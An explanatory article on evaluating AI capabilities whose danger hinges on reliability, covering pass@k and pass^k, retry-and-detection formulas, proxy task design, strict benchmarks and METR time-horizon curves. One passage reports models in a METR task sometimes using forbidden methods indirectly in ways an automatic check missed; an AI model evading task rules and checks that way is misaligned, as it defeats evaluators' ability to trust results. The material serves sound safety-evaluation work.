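# Measuring dangerous AI capabilities that depend on precision

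## What it means for a dangerous capability to depend on precision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, work that leads to serious harm, such as breaking into a critical computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, often before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run others. The result is usually a success rate, such as 40% of tasks solved or an exercise finished in three runs out of ten.

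A dangerous capability depends on precision if a small error, or a single one, would ruin the harmful result and the people involved could not easily notice it, repair it or start over. The danger implied by a given success rate therefore depends on the task. An attacker who can try any number of times can succeed despite failing nine times in ten, but in a long or delicate task one mistake, perhaps an unnoticed one, can undo all the earlier work. "Precision-dependent" is a descriptive label rather than an established term, and researchers who work on the problem mostly write about reliability.

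### When a capability counts as dangerous

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, defines a capability as dangerous if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so impressive skill alone is not enough. The capability is *significantly* dangerous if that change lets more people cause the harm, or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can cause it.

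Because reliability is on that list, a model can meet CSIS's definition without supplying any new knowledge. Suppose trained people already get a published procedure right one time in fifty, and a model's help with troubleshooting raises this to one time in two. That increase can be enough, even if every fact they used was already available.

CSIS pictures the path to harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The rungs are the actor's money, materials, expertise, access and staff. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a lone novice has few, so the rungs a model adds may get the laboratory through the gate but leave the novice well below it. In one of CSIS's milder examples, a model can write any amount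 of propaganda, but the propagandist may still lack an audience that trusts the source.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, notes that harm to the public often occurs only after a chain of tasks has succeeded, and that a model helps with some of those tasks and not others. Its threat profiles therefore name the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. The guidelines cover marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what existed without it. Similarly, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. Company policies use similar language. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, covers capabilities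 that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Success rates, reliability and repeated attempts

The success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, over a stated set of tasks and runs. An evaluator can define the goal loosely or strictly, and where precision matters, a loose definition hides the errors that matter most. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a strict definition in its benchmark for AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) in business software. An agent succeeds only if it produces exactly the required effects and no wrong extra ones. For example, an agent fails if it issues the right refund but also cancels someone else's order.

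Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. Others use the word more loosely. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task at which an agent should succeed "with a given level of reliability" (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), meaning a given success rate across many tasks of similar length. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, which splits reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and bounded severity of failures.

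Rabanser and colleagues' score for consistent outcomes measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether that result is success or failure. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, the score is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which they then average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and an agent that always fails also scores 1. A high score is therefore not a sign of danger on its own, because a precision-dependent harm requires an agent that succeeds consistently. Success and consistency did not rise together in their tests. Across 15 models released over about two years, accuracy climbed while overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These tests covered everyday assistant and customer-service work, so applying the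 finding to harmful tasks would require further testing.

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. Researchers in code generation use pass@k because automatic tests pick out the working program and failures do no harm. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that serve retail and airline customers, because a company cannot keep the best of eight conversations and discard the rest. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

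To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts c successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{k}} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominators count the ways to pick k runs out of n. The numerator on the left counts the picks that contain only failures, and the numerator on the right counts those that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and k is 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs, of which 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. The same ten runs therefore give a pass@3 of 97% (1 − 4/120) and a pass^3 of 17% (20/120).

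*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Neither estimate is reliable at the extremes. When no trial succeeds, pass@k and its apparent standard error are both zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this does not establish that the true probability is zero. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the formulas hold for exchangeable trials, which requires that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Evaluators meet this condition by resetting the test environment, which an attacker cannot do with a real target.

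### Other meanings of "precision"

"Precision" has at least three established uses that have little to do with how exactly someone must perform a harmful task. In machine learning, a classifier's precision is the share of the items it flags that belong to the flagged class. If a misuse filter flags 100 conversations and 80 of them are malicious, its precision is 80%, however many malicious conversations it missed.

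*Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026) defines precision as how closely repeated outputs agree. In its marksmanship analogy, accuracy is where the average shot lands, and precision is how tightly the shots group. Precision in this sense is close to reliability, except that a precise model can be consistently wrong. In Andrikopoulos's own trial, a model failed one coding task in all five runs, each time for the same reason. After he added a single written rule, it succeeded in all five. This is an independent researcher's preprint with very few runs, so it only illustrates the idea. But the example is worrying for anyone assessing danger, because if a system always fails in the same way, someone who finds the cause may be able to remove every failure at once.

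Finally, statisticians call an estimate precise if its confidence interval is narrow. METR (2026) warns that "Time horizon is not precise" in a post on the limits of this measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a system succeeds at a stated rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate at a 50% success rate was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval's width reflects the evaluator's uncertainty, and it can be narrow or wide whether the system makes mistakes often or rarely.

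### What decides how much precision a harm needs

How much precision is needed depends on the task and its circumstances. It depends mostly on whether the actor can notice an error, whether the actor can repair it, what resources another attempt takes, whether a failed attempt exposes the actor, and whether a skilled person checks the work.

Noticing errors comes first because the rest depends on it. An actor who cannot tell a good result from a bad one gets no benefit from a high pass@k, because they cannot pick out the one success in ten attempts. In much computer work, the result is clear at once because the program either runs or doesn't. CSIS attributes part of the rapid progress in cyber capability to this, since developers can most easily train skills that are easy to validate. In other work, an early mistake stays invisible until the end. METR's post gives a rough estimate that some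 tasks that are both reliability-critical and hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. That figure applies to ordinary automation, where a firm weighs errors against the cost of employing someone. A person bent on harm may accept much worse odds, so it would be a mistake to treat 98% as the threshold for danger.

Once the actor has noticed an error, the harm to the plan depends on how hard the error is to fix. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can restore a sample that the last step used up. Many errors fall between these extremes, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its risk models miss them. The models record each step as a success or a failure, but in reality a step can partly succeed, with flaws that can make recovery harder or make a later step less likely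 to succeed.

Retrying a software task may take a few minutes and some computing time, while retrying physical work uses up materials and laboratory time and sometimes takes months. A system with a 10% success rate needs ten attempts on average to succeed once. That matters little if each attempt costs a dollar, but it is ruinous if each attempt uses up the whole stock of something scarce.

Exposure differs from cost because the actor does not control it. A failed break-in can trigger an alarm, and the network's owner can then shut the intruder out, repair the weakness or call the police. Any further attempt then faces a different target. This violates the condition of exchangeable trials, so a pass@k from a test environment that resets itself will overstate what an attacker could achieve against such a target.

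Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A human reviewer can catch an assistant's errors, but in a misuse scenario that reviewer is the person trying to cause harm. An expert who can spot a bad step gets good use out of an unreliable model, whereas a novice who follows the same advice inherits every error in it. This complicates any simple ranking of who is most dangerous with AI help, because the novice has the most to gain but needs the most reliable model, while the expert can manage with a less reliable one but already had most of the necessary skills.

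### From the questions to numbers

Three formulas show how much the answers matter. Each assumes independence, meaning that the outcome of one step or attempt does not change the chances of the next.

Take first a job of n steps, each of which the system gets right with probability p. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and all of them with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = p^{n}$$

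If a task has 20 independent steps and all of them must succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of finishing. At 95% per step, the chance is 36%. The two systems differ by only four points on a test of single steps, but the first finishes the task more than twice as often. A 90% chance of finishing requires about 99.5% reliability on every step. The same calculation gives pass^k, the chance that all k repeated runs of one task succeed, with the number of runs in place of the number of steps.

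If the system, or a person working with it, catches and fixes an error with probability r, the chance of getting past a step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. When p is 95%, fixing four errors in five raises the chance of getting past each step to 99%, and the chance of completing a 20-step job from 36% to 82%. A model that got each step right 99% of the time without repair would have the same chance of completing the job.

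Real runs depart from $p^n$. For instance, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate of later steps in some models. Even when steps are not independent, the chance that every step succeeds cannot exceed the chance that the least likely step does. This is why the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises that weak performance on a single subtask can be strong evidence that a model will do badly on the whole chain. The inference fails if the actor can complete that subtask by other means, which is another reason to specify the actor.

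Now suppose that one success is enough and that the actor has k attempts. All k fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^{k}$$

A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Even at 1% per attempt, 230 attempts bring the chance to 90%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the system fails because it lacks necessary knowledge, it will fail for the same reason on every attempt.

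The formula for exposure needs one more quantity. Let defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d, let detection end the effort, and let the actor otherwise try again without limit. An unseen failure puts the actor back at the starting point, so it drops out of the account. Eventual success then depends only on how likely a success is compared with a detected failure, whose probability is (1 − p)d:

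$$P(\text{eventual success}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

For p = 10% and d = 1%, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009), or about 92%. For the same system with d = 50%, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. The formula allows unlimited attempts, so the actor's patience and money also matter. With a limit of ten attempts, the 92% falls to about 63%, but the 18% hardly changes because the actor has nearly always succeeded or been detected by then. In practice, defenders also learn from what they see, so d may rise with repeated attempts.

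The table shows the chance of eventual success for that system, which succeeds on 10% of attempts, and the success rate per attempt that an actor would need for a 90% chance of eventual success.

| Situation | Chance of eventual success at 10% per attempt | Success rate per attempt for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 10% | 90% |
| Ten attempts, no detection | 65% | 21% |
| Unlimited attempts, defenders detect 1% of failures | 92% | 8% |
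| Unlimited attempts, defenders detect 50% of failures | 18% | 82% |

An evaluator who reports "10%" has therefore described a dangerous system in one scenario and a weak one in another.

Suppose each attempt takes twenty steps, all of which must succeed. The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, is then 36% if each step is 95% reliable and 82% if each step is 99% reliable. If defenders detect half of all failures, moving from 95% to 99% per step raises the chance of eventual success from 53% to 90%. If they detect one failure in a hundred, it raises that chance from 98% to just under 100%. The greater reliability that CSIS counts as a mark of significant danger therefore matters a great deal when defenders detect failures often, but little when they rarely do, because the less reliable system is already dangerous enough to succeed almost every time.

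## Designing tasks in which one mistake can decide the outcome

All of these formulas require a success rate, which an evaluator cannot measure by letting a model attempt the harm. The evaluator needs a *proxy task*, a safe task that requires the same abilities as the harmful act. When the harm depends on precision, mistakes must also cause failure as easily in the proxy as in the harmful act, or the measured success rate will be too high.

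### From a feared act to a safe test

If the dangerous task is a long laboratory procedure that uses up a scarce material, the evaluator can substitute a harmless procedure with about as many steps and as little room for error, and have a volunteer follow the model's instructions. If the danger is a computer break-in, the evaluator could have the model attack an isolated practice network that the evaluator owns. In both cases, the goal should be a result that a grader can check, such as a finished sample of a stated purity. A goal like "shows a good grasp of the procedure" would let a model pass without finishing anything.

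The evaluator then sets retries and feedback to match the real situation. If the actor would have enough material for one attempt, the volunteer gets one portion. If an alarm would end a real break-in, it ends the test run. The evaluator also removes error messages that no real actor would see, because the model could use them to learn when to go back and repair its work. Some evidence suggests that such limits matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's main study of how AI success changes with task length, included two tasks in which an agent had to work out a hidden function and each probe carried a penalty. Both were among the hardest tasks of their length for the models.

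Before the first run, the evaluator lists the errors that count as failure. The list depends on the assumed actor's skill, because an expert can correct some errors that would ruin a novice's work. Making the list in advance stops the evaluator from explaining away an inconvenient result.

### Three scores for the same run

In an invented run of a harmless ten-step procedure with a single sample, the model gets the first five steps right, gives a wrong temperature at step six that destroys the sample, and then directs the last four steps correctly on the ruined sample. An evaluator who gives partial credit records 90%, and one who scores all-or-nothing records 0%. A third, whose rubric separates critical errors from minor ones, records a failure caused by one critical error. The table adds two more invented runs.

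| Run | Partial credit | All-or-nothing | Rubric of critical and minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps right, sample destroyed at step six | 90% | 0 | Fail, one critical error |
| Nine steps right, one tube mislabelled | 90% | 0 | Pass, one minor error |
| Every step wrong | 0% | 0 | Fail, several critical errors |

With partial credit, the score doesn't show that the first run produced nothing. Four of its nine points are for work on a ruined sample, and a model could average 90% without ever finishing the procedure. Kwa and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When they used continuous scores instead of pass or fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was nearly two hours. They consider this an overstatement because a model can average half marks on most tasks more easily than it can match human performance half the time. In their main analysis, they therefore converted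 every score to pass or fail, with the pass mark set at human performance.

All-or-nothing scoring hides how close a run came and what went wrong. That can be falsely reassuring in a test for danger, because a run that produces a usable sample but mislabels the tube still scores 0. The score can also stay at 0 while a model improves from four correct steps to nine, then jump when the model fixes one remaining fault, so an evaluator who watched only that score would get very little warning of the jump.

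The rubric gives the most informative result for these three runs, but its score doesn't show that someone had to judge which errors are critical and which are minor. Several minor losses of material can together leave too little to finish the task. A model can also make a fatal error that nobody thought to list. Expert reviews of biological plans count critical failures, so they depend on the same kind of judgement.

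Kwa and colleagues used a graded version of such a rubric for a handful of real programming jobs from their organisation. A solution scored 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed small changes before use, 0.75 if it was usable despite trivial flaws, and 1 if it was ready as it was. The large gap between 0.25 and 0.75 separates work that someone can use from work that someone must first repair. An evaluator who keeps a full record of each run can report all three kinds of score with little extra work.

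### A legal benchmark that gives zero for one material error

Legal work offers a harmless example of strict scoring. In May 2026, Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, published a benchmark of 1,250 tasks. Each task gives an agent a short instruction, a set of client documents and a piece of work to produce, such as a memo on the risks in a company takeover. Experts wrote more than 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria, about 60 per task, and an agent completes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) defend this rule in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. They argue that a report which finds eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the sale.

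Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version on 120 private tasks. At its launch in July 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks, according to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Thirteen of the 28 models completed none. If each task had 60 criteria and misses were independent, a model that met 93.6% of the criteria would complete about 2% of the tasks. The actual 14.2% is much higher, which suggests that Claude Fable 5's misses were concentrated in some of the tasks.

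*Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, from Artificial Analysis, describes a later version that adds a penalty for a single error. Three AI judges grade each piece of work, and a check looks for hallucinations, which are claims that the source documents do not support. One *material* hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every criterion. Minor hallucinations do not affect the score.

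Two models can get almost the same score even though one often makes things up and the other more often leaves things out. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 8.9%. It met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the 15 leading entries, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6%. It averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task but met fewer of the criteria (90.6%). Artificial Analysis publishes these figures separately, along with the share of tasks on which a model missed no more than one or two criteria, so readers can see the difference.

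This benchmark's grading is strict, but an agent can reread and correct its memo before submitting it, and an early mistake changes nothing in the client's documents. A high score would show that a model can catch its own errors in time, but not how it performs when the first error destroys the sample.

### How messiness relates to success

Kwa and colleagues looked at features of the work itself. Their suite contained 170 tasks, mostly in software. They rated the longer ones, which take people from a minute to many hours, for "messiness", a set of 16 features that they expected to make real work harder than benchmark tasks. Five of these features bear most directly on precision:

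- **Limited resources.** Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses.
- **No easy reset.** The agent cannot easily return to the starting state.
- **Irreversible mistakes.** A relatively weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowered the best achievable score.
- **Exploited weaknesses.** An opponent takes advantage of any poor move.
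- **No means of checking.** The task provides no way for the agent to check its answer during the run.

The other features include changing environments, unclear scoring rules, real-time coordination and unfamiliar situations. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in each task, and the total was the task's score, from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. By comparison, the researchers judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

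Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. But models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

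This is useful evidence that tidy benchmarks overstate models' abilities, but weak evidence about precision. The score weights every feature equally, so a task can score 5 even if no mistake in it is irreversible, and the 8-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of irreversibility. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose features they already believed were hard for current models, which may exaggerate the relationship. The relationship may also fit much older or newer models less well.

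### The shortage of punishing tasks

The more serious limit is that "very few tasks are punishing of single mistakes", as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a list of ways their tasks differ from real work. The one exception they name is submitting an answer too early. They add that tasks demanding very high reliability are scarce in the suite because models are difficult to measure on them.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Twelve of the GPT-4 runs failed because the model kept repeating an action that did not work, but only two of the o1 runs did. They count this improvement in adapting to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons have grown. A model has little chance to adapt in a task that one mistake can end, so part of the measured progress may not carry over to such tasks. Half of the o1 failures came from giving up early, which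 includes submitting an answer without checking it. Submission was therefore a common place to fail, and in most of these tasks it is the only step that can't be undone. The comparison between the models is only suggestive, because the samples are small and o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in the online publication Transformer, bases its criticism of task realism on this list of differences. Besides the lack of punishment for single mistakes, the list includes automatic scoring, generous resources, unchanging environments and the absence of other agents. Witkin calls many of the tasks "extremely unrealistic" and argues that people risk reading too much even into METR's 80% time horizons, which require more reliability than the better-known 50% figures. This matters a great deal for harms that depend on precision, because a model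 that succeeds on 80% of tasks where it can correct itself may do much worse on tasks where it can't.

Witkin also reads one of METR's graphs as showing that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. This result is harder to interpret than he suggests, because the messier tasks also tended to be longer, and models succeed less often on longer tasks. The graph is also out of date, since it ends in May 2025 and METR estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it published the study, although that estimate is not specific to messy tasks.

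METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments when Transformer published them. Its closest thing to a reply is a January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons, in which Kwa answers critics in general without naming Witkin. He concedes that the tasks differ from real work in how messy they are, how well defined they are, and how much background knowledge they require, and explains that every benchmark has to trade realism against variety and cost. He still defends the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, which he considers more important than the exact time horizon of any one model.

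That is a reasonable defence of the trend, and the similar progress on messier tasks supports it. But even the messier half of the suite contained few punishing tasks, so the defence does not answer the criticism about them. Someone assessing a precision-dependent harm needs to know how reliable a model is when mistakes are final, and a trend on forgiving tasks cannot show that. Witkin goes further and concludes that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. The lack of punishing tasks does not justify so broad a claim, which also depends on his objections to how METR timed people and to tasks whose solutions were already public.

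### Why punishing tasks are expensive and hard to grade

Kwa and colleagues left out punishing tasks, in which one mistake can ruin the attempt, partly to save money. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and counts only the successful attempts. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. If a task takes eight hours and people succeed half the time, METR would pay for about 16 hours of work to get one usable time. If a hidden mistake could ruin the task and only one person in five succeeded, METR would pay for about 40 hours. At $75 an hour, the middle of the range that Witkin reports for METR's basic pay, the cost of each usable time would rise from $1,200 to $3,000, and METR wants several for each task.

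Automatic grading is inexpensive, but it suits tasks with a clear final answer. A fatal mistake in the middle of a job may leave no trace in the finished product, so the grader must also check the steps the model took. It has to recognise fatal errors that its designers did not foresee, without failing a sound but unusual method. Even simple prohibitions can be hard to check automatically. In one of METR's machine-learning tasks, models sometimes used forbidden methods indirectly, and the automatic check could not detect this, although Kwa and colleagues say it made no meaningful difference to their results.

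Human graders can judge such cases if they know the work well. METR had people grade solutions to programming jobs from its own organisation. The scores of programmers who maintained the code agreed closely, with correlations of 88–91%. Outside contractors took more than twice as long per solution, and their scores agreed much less, at 50–60%. A strict test therefore needs scarce experts for grading as well as design. Grading mistakes also matter more as the success rate being measured approaches 100%.

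Kwa also points out in the METR post that developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade, by rewarding each success. They now do this on a large scale, so models get extensive practice at the kind of work that is easiest to test. An evaluator who wants gradable tasks that do not overstate real performance has to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training, which Kwa considers hard.

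### What a safe substitute leaves out

Making a proxy safe often makes it easier than the real act. A harmless material may tolerate a temperature that would ruin the dangerous one, and a practice network may have nobody watching it. An evaluator may also split a dangerous procedure into harmless parts and test each separately, but this omits the errors that pass from one part to the next. A proxy can also be harder than the real act, for example if it uses an obscure procedure that the model has read far less about. The measured success rate can therefore be too high or too low.

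The largest distortions may come from moving a task into another medium. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to operate a computer visually than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. A written test of a laboratory procedure could therefore greatly overstate how well a model would do if it had to control the equipment itself. The test may be much more accurate if a capable person does the physical work.

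A proxy that seems as hard as the real task to a person may not be as hard for a model, so evaluators cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to match the two. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and made the request vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led the model to search for a phrase that did not appear in the documents, while the vaguer request led it to search more widely. This result comes from one task with about a hundred runs.

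Evaluators can rarely check a proxy task against the real act, because the test is meant to avoid carrying out that act. But they can change one feature of the proxy at a time, for instance by running the same harmless procedure with and without spare material. If success falls from 80% to 30% without it, the model was relying on second attempts, and the 30% is the better guide to how it would perform on a harmful act that allows only one attempt.

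## Plotting success against difficulty

A single proxy task gives a success rate at one level of difficulty, but the harmful act may be longer or harder than the proxy. Evaluators therefore run a model on many tasks, from trivial to very hard, and plot its success rate against task difficulty. In the best-known plot of this kind, METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs, fits a curve to the results, and reads off the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a chosen success rate.

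METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Causing a harm that leaves almost no room for error may require a success rate of 95% or 99%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required rate rises, and the highest rate at which the data still support an estimate.

### From human times to a curve

METR begins by timing people as they complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from specialists in software, machine learning and security with about five years of experience on average. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a small program of system commands), takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes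 eight hours.

A task's difficulty is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One slow worker therefore has less effect on the geometric mean. METR estimates that the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate, which is especially common for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

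The model then attempts every task, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR adjusts this software on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and every run counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so each task in a family of four counted half as much as a task that was the only one in its family.

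The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and S(t) is the model's predicted success rate. Fitting the curve gives h and β for each model. h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of β(log h − log t), which shows that it depends on the logarithm of human time. Going from one minute to two therefore changes the logarithm as much as going from one hour to two.

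The role of β is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this curve the odds are

$$\frac{S(t)}{1-S(t)} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by $2^{\beta}$, so the odds double if β is 1 but rise by only about 40% if β is 0.5.

Kwa and colleagues found that the curve fits fairly well, although success drops abruptly between tasks that take people less than a minute and longer ones. They computed confidence intervals from 10,000 random resamples of task families, tasks and runs. Other curves are possible, such as one with a constant hazard rate, in which the chance of failing is the same in every minute of work.

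### What a higher success rate costs

To find the horizon at a success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and solve for t. Turning both sides upside down gives

$$1+\left(\frac{t_q}{h}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{1}{q}$$

Subtracting 1 leaves (1 − q)/q on the right. Raising both sides to the power 1/β and multiplying by h then gives

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At q = 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At any higher rate the bracket is less than 1 and the horizon is shorter, and β determines how much shorter. The table shows how many times shorter than the 50% horizon a task must be to meet a higher required accuracy.

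| Required success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 16 times | 39 times |
| 95% | 19 times | 40 times | 135 times |
| 99% | 99 times | 312 times | about 2,100 times |

The last few percentage points of success are hard to gain because they require a large increase in the odds. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1 to 4, but going from 80% to 99% raises them from 4 to 99, a factor of about 25. When β is low, each halving of the task raises the odds only a little, so reaching 99% takes a great many halvings.

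Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. They concluded that even models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks could not reliably do tasks of moderate length. These results are now out of date, because newer models have much longer horizons and the gap has changed.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

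Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured on its original suite in December 2025, had an unusually large gap between its time horizons at 50% and 80% success. They were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

These two figures are enough to recover β. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times the 80% horizon. Since the curve makes this ratio equal to $4^{1/\beta}$,

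$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.371} \approx 0.58$$

With this β, the formula gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% and about 2 minutes at 95%. At 99%, it gives

$$t_{99\%} = 289 \text{ minutes} \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right)^{1/0.585} \approx 7 \text{ seconds}$$

The 7-second figure is an extrapolation that shows how sensitive the horizon is to the required success rate. It does not measure how Claude Opus 4.5 performs on 7-second tasks. Doubling the 80% horizon from 27 to 54 minutes, with the same 50% horizon, would raise the extrapolated figure to 67 seconds, about ten times as long. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require far more tasks and almost no faulty ones.

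The tasks at the two ends of the curve also differ in kind. In the original suite, tasks that take people under a minute are single steps, such as choosing a file name, while hour-long tasks require planning, testing and correction. A seven-second task is therefore not a small piece of a five-hour one. Success also drops abruptly between the shortest tasks and the rest, which is a reason not to fit one smooth curve to both.

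The distinction also matters when applying a horizon to a long procedure. METR counts work as one task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Suppose a harmful plan requires 20 separate 15-minute jobs, all of which must succeed. The whole plan takes a person five hours, and the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of about 49% at that length. But the curve gives 85% for each 15-minute job, and if the jobs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is only about 4%. An evaluator who read the curve at five hours would therefore greatly overstate the danger. A model can often go back and repair its earlier work in a single long task, whereas one uncorrected failure among the 20 jobs is enough to make this plan fail.

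### How hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon

METR's post on the limits of time horizons warns that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. The curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower parts cannot be fitted separately. If a model improves on tasks it usually fails, the whole curve can flatten, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model does no worse on easy tasks.

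An invented example makes this concrete. An old model and a new one attempt equal numbers of tasks at three lengths.

| Task length for a person | Old model's success rate | New model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 50 hours | 20% | 40% |

The old model's results lie exactly on a logistic curve, with a 50% horizon of 5 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The new model does at least as well at every task length, but fitting the same kind of curve to its results gives a higher 50% horizon, about 11 hours, and a lower 80% horizon, about 17 minutes. The new model's better result at 50 hours makes the fitted curve flatter, so the curve passes below the 80% that the model actually achieved on half-hour tasks.

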